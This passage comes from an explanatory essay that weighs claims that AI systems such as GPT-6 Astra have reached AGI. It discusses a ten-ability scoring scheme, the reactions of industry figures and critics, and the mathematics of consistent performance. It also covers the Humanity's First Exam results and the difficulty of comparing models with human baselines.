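| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain was in long-term memory or speed. It got full marks in only two of the ten abilities. It scored zero for storing memories, which means it couldn't, for instance, summarize the ending of a novel draft that a user had shown it the day before.

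The 57% does not measure whether a system is human-level in all areas, because strong results in mathematics can make up for weak ones in vision. The paper acknowledges that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. It therefore recommends reporting all ten scores, and it accepts that other weightings would be reasonable.

People grade the tasks by hand, and the authors expect different graders to reach different totals. They list no human score beside those of the two models. Full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so most graduates would presumably score below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, adds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted.

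A harder disagreement concerns memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search as workarounds that create an illusion of general ability. Long prompts are expensive, and they argue that such prompts won't work for tasks that take days or weeks. But people rely on notebooks and libraries too, and a customer may not care whether the memory is inside the model. OpenAI's preferred ARC-AGI-3 settings also raise the question of whether outside memory should count as part of an AI's ability, since much of the benefit came from software that carried the model's earlier reasoning forward.

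On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of GPT-6 Astra's marks would probably be higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar skill. GPT-5's overall score of 57% is therefore not a reliable measure of the AI systems of late 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

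At a briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the briefing. He added, "I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

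None of this shows which definition Astra had met. OpenAI's own definition is the natural candidate, but the launch table included no comparison with human professionals, and the company's earlier comparison, GDPval, covered only well-specified computer work. Brockman instead cited ARC-AGI-3, but success at puzzle games is poor evidence of ability at most economically valuable work.

ARC Prize did not accept that inference even from its own benchmark. It called the result meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which leaves open whether Astra is AGI. At the benchmark's launch, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

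On 6 September Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement. But it accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

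The accusation may be fair, but it doesn't support Huang's claim. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived has to supply a standard and evidence, whatever standard the critic prefers, and Huang supplied neither. Marcus also gave the model some credit. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes him as writing that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus felt vindicated that the model built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade.

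Two academics objected on different grounds in Information Age. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disputed the universal claim and said he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do". Johnson argued that no definition or test was stable enough to support the judgment. If she is right, none can support a confident statement that Astra is not AGI either.

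Live Science also contrasted the claim with results from Artificial Analysis, which found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Those results are a good reason to doubt that Astra was better than the older model at everything, but they have little bearing on whether it matches humans because they compare one model with another.

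In November OpenAI's Noam Brown described GPT-6.2 Astra as surpassing "top human intelligence in some domains", according to thezvi. That is far easier to defend than a claim about all domains, and the first Astra had already proved or disproved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. Brown's claim is compatible with AI not being human-level in all areas. But it means little unless the domains are named, because calculators have long surpassed the best humans at arithmetic.

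Users' reports on the new model fit both statements. The newsletter's author says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested it switched back to it. Several people working on mathematics praised it warmly. These are anecdotes from people who were mostly comparing it with other AI models, but such unevenness would be hard to see in an average score.

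### Right once and right every time

Even within one area, being able to do a task is different from doing it correctly every time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

P(all n correct) = pⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of giving 100 correct answers in a row. If it copied 100 invoices, it would usually get at least one wrong. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, it would need an accuracy of about 99.95%, or one error in roughly 2,000 attempts.

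Two models with 99% accuracy can also fail in different ways. One might fail at random on 1% of its attempts, while the other always fails the same 1% of questions. Each has a 37% chance of correctly answering 100 different questions chosen at random. If a user instead picks one question at random and asks it 100 times, the first model still has a 37% chance of answering correctly every time, but the second has a 99% chance. Users can learn which questions the second model fails and avoid them, but the first model's errors could occur on any question.

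Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Each model gets a single exchange and no tools.

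The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which requires only one success in repeated attempts. On a strict measure, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of their errors therefore look more like lapses than missing abilities. Other models were much less consistent, and the widest gap between the lenient and strict measures was 80 points.

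These scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues wrote an initial question for each group and kept it only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd. This selection makes models look less reliable than they would on ordinary questions. Some questions may also have qualified by chance, since even a question that each model gets right 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 tries.

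Humanity's Last Exam applied a similar rule at the harder end of the scale, rejecting any question that a leading model could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). A poor first score on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects how the questions were chosen. Later models can improve quickly, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the easier exam over the previous six months. Google has invited the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong, which should keep the benchmark difficult but will make scores from different dates harder to compare.

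### Did people have to meet the same standard?

Kelly and colleagues describe their questions as tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much lower standard than perfect consistency. People misread signs and miscount mugs, especially when they are tired or bored. Someone with an independent 95% chance of answering each version of a question correctly would get all four versions right only 81% of the time, and less often if asked to repeat them.

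A fair comparison would give the same people every version several times and apply the strict measure to each person. People remember their previous answers, so asking them related versions works better than repeating an identical question.

Average human scores can't replace such a test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, an earlier test with success rates from 189 residents of the US and the UK, aged 19 to 78. Its dataset has no information about individual participants. If 90% of people answered each of ten questions correctly, nine people in ten might have got everything right, or every person might have made one mistake. The average would be the same whether most people were perfectly reliable or nobody was.

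The human standard also depends on the job. Pilots use checklists and accountants check one another's work because individuals make errors. A company deciding whether to automate such work should compare people using their usual checks to the model using whatever checks it would have in practice.

### Why a failed test may not show inability

A correct answer shows that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat, guess or remember the solution. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model can't, because the prompt, the harness or a limit on reply length may have caused the error. For example, the GPQA Diamond run that cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies short would have wrongly suggested that the model was below expert level.

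Critics can draw conclusions without trying every possible prompt. Failures that persist across several reasonable setups are good evidence of a real limit, and a developer who says that better elicitation would help can demonstrate it. How much elicitation is appropriate also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs to know what a model can do when the most skilled people use it, while a customer needs to know what it does with ordinary instructions, so for the customer a failure that only an expert could prevent still counts.

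Kelly and colleagues found that visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text and symbols. This suggests a weakness in how the models perceive images, and makes it unlikely that they simply needed longer to think. But the models were not allowed to use tools, so they could not enlarge part of a picture and check again, as a person looking at a photograph can.
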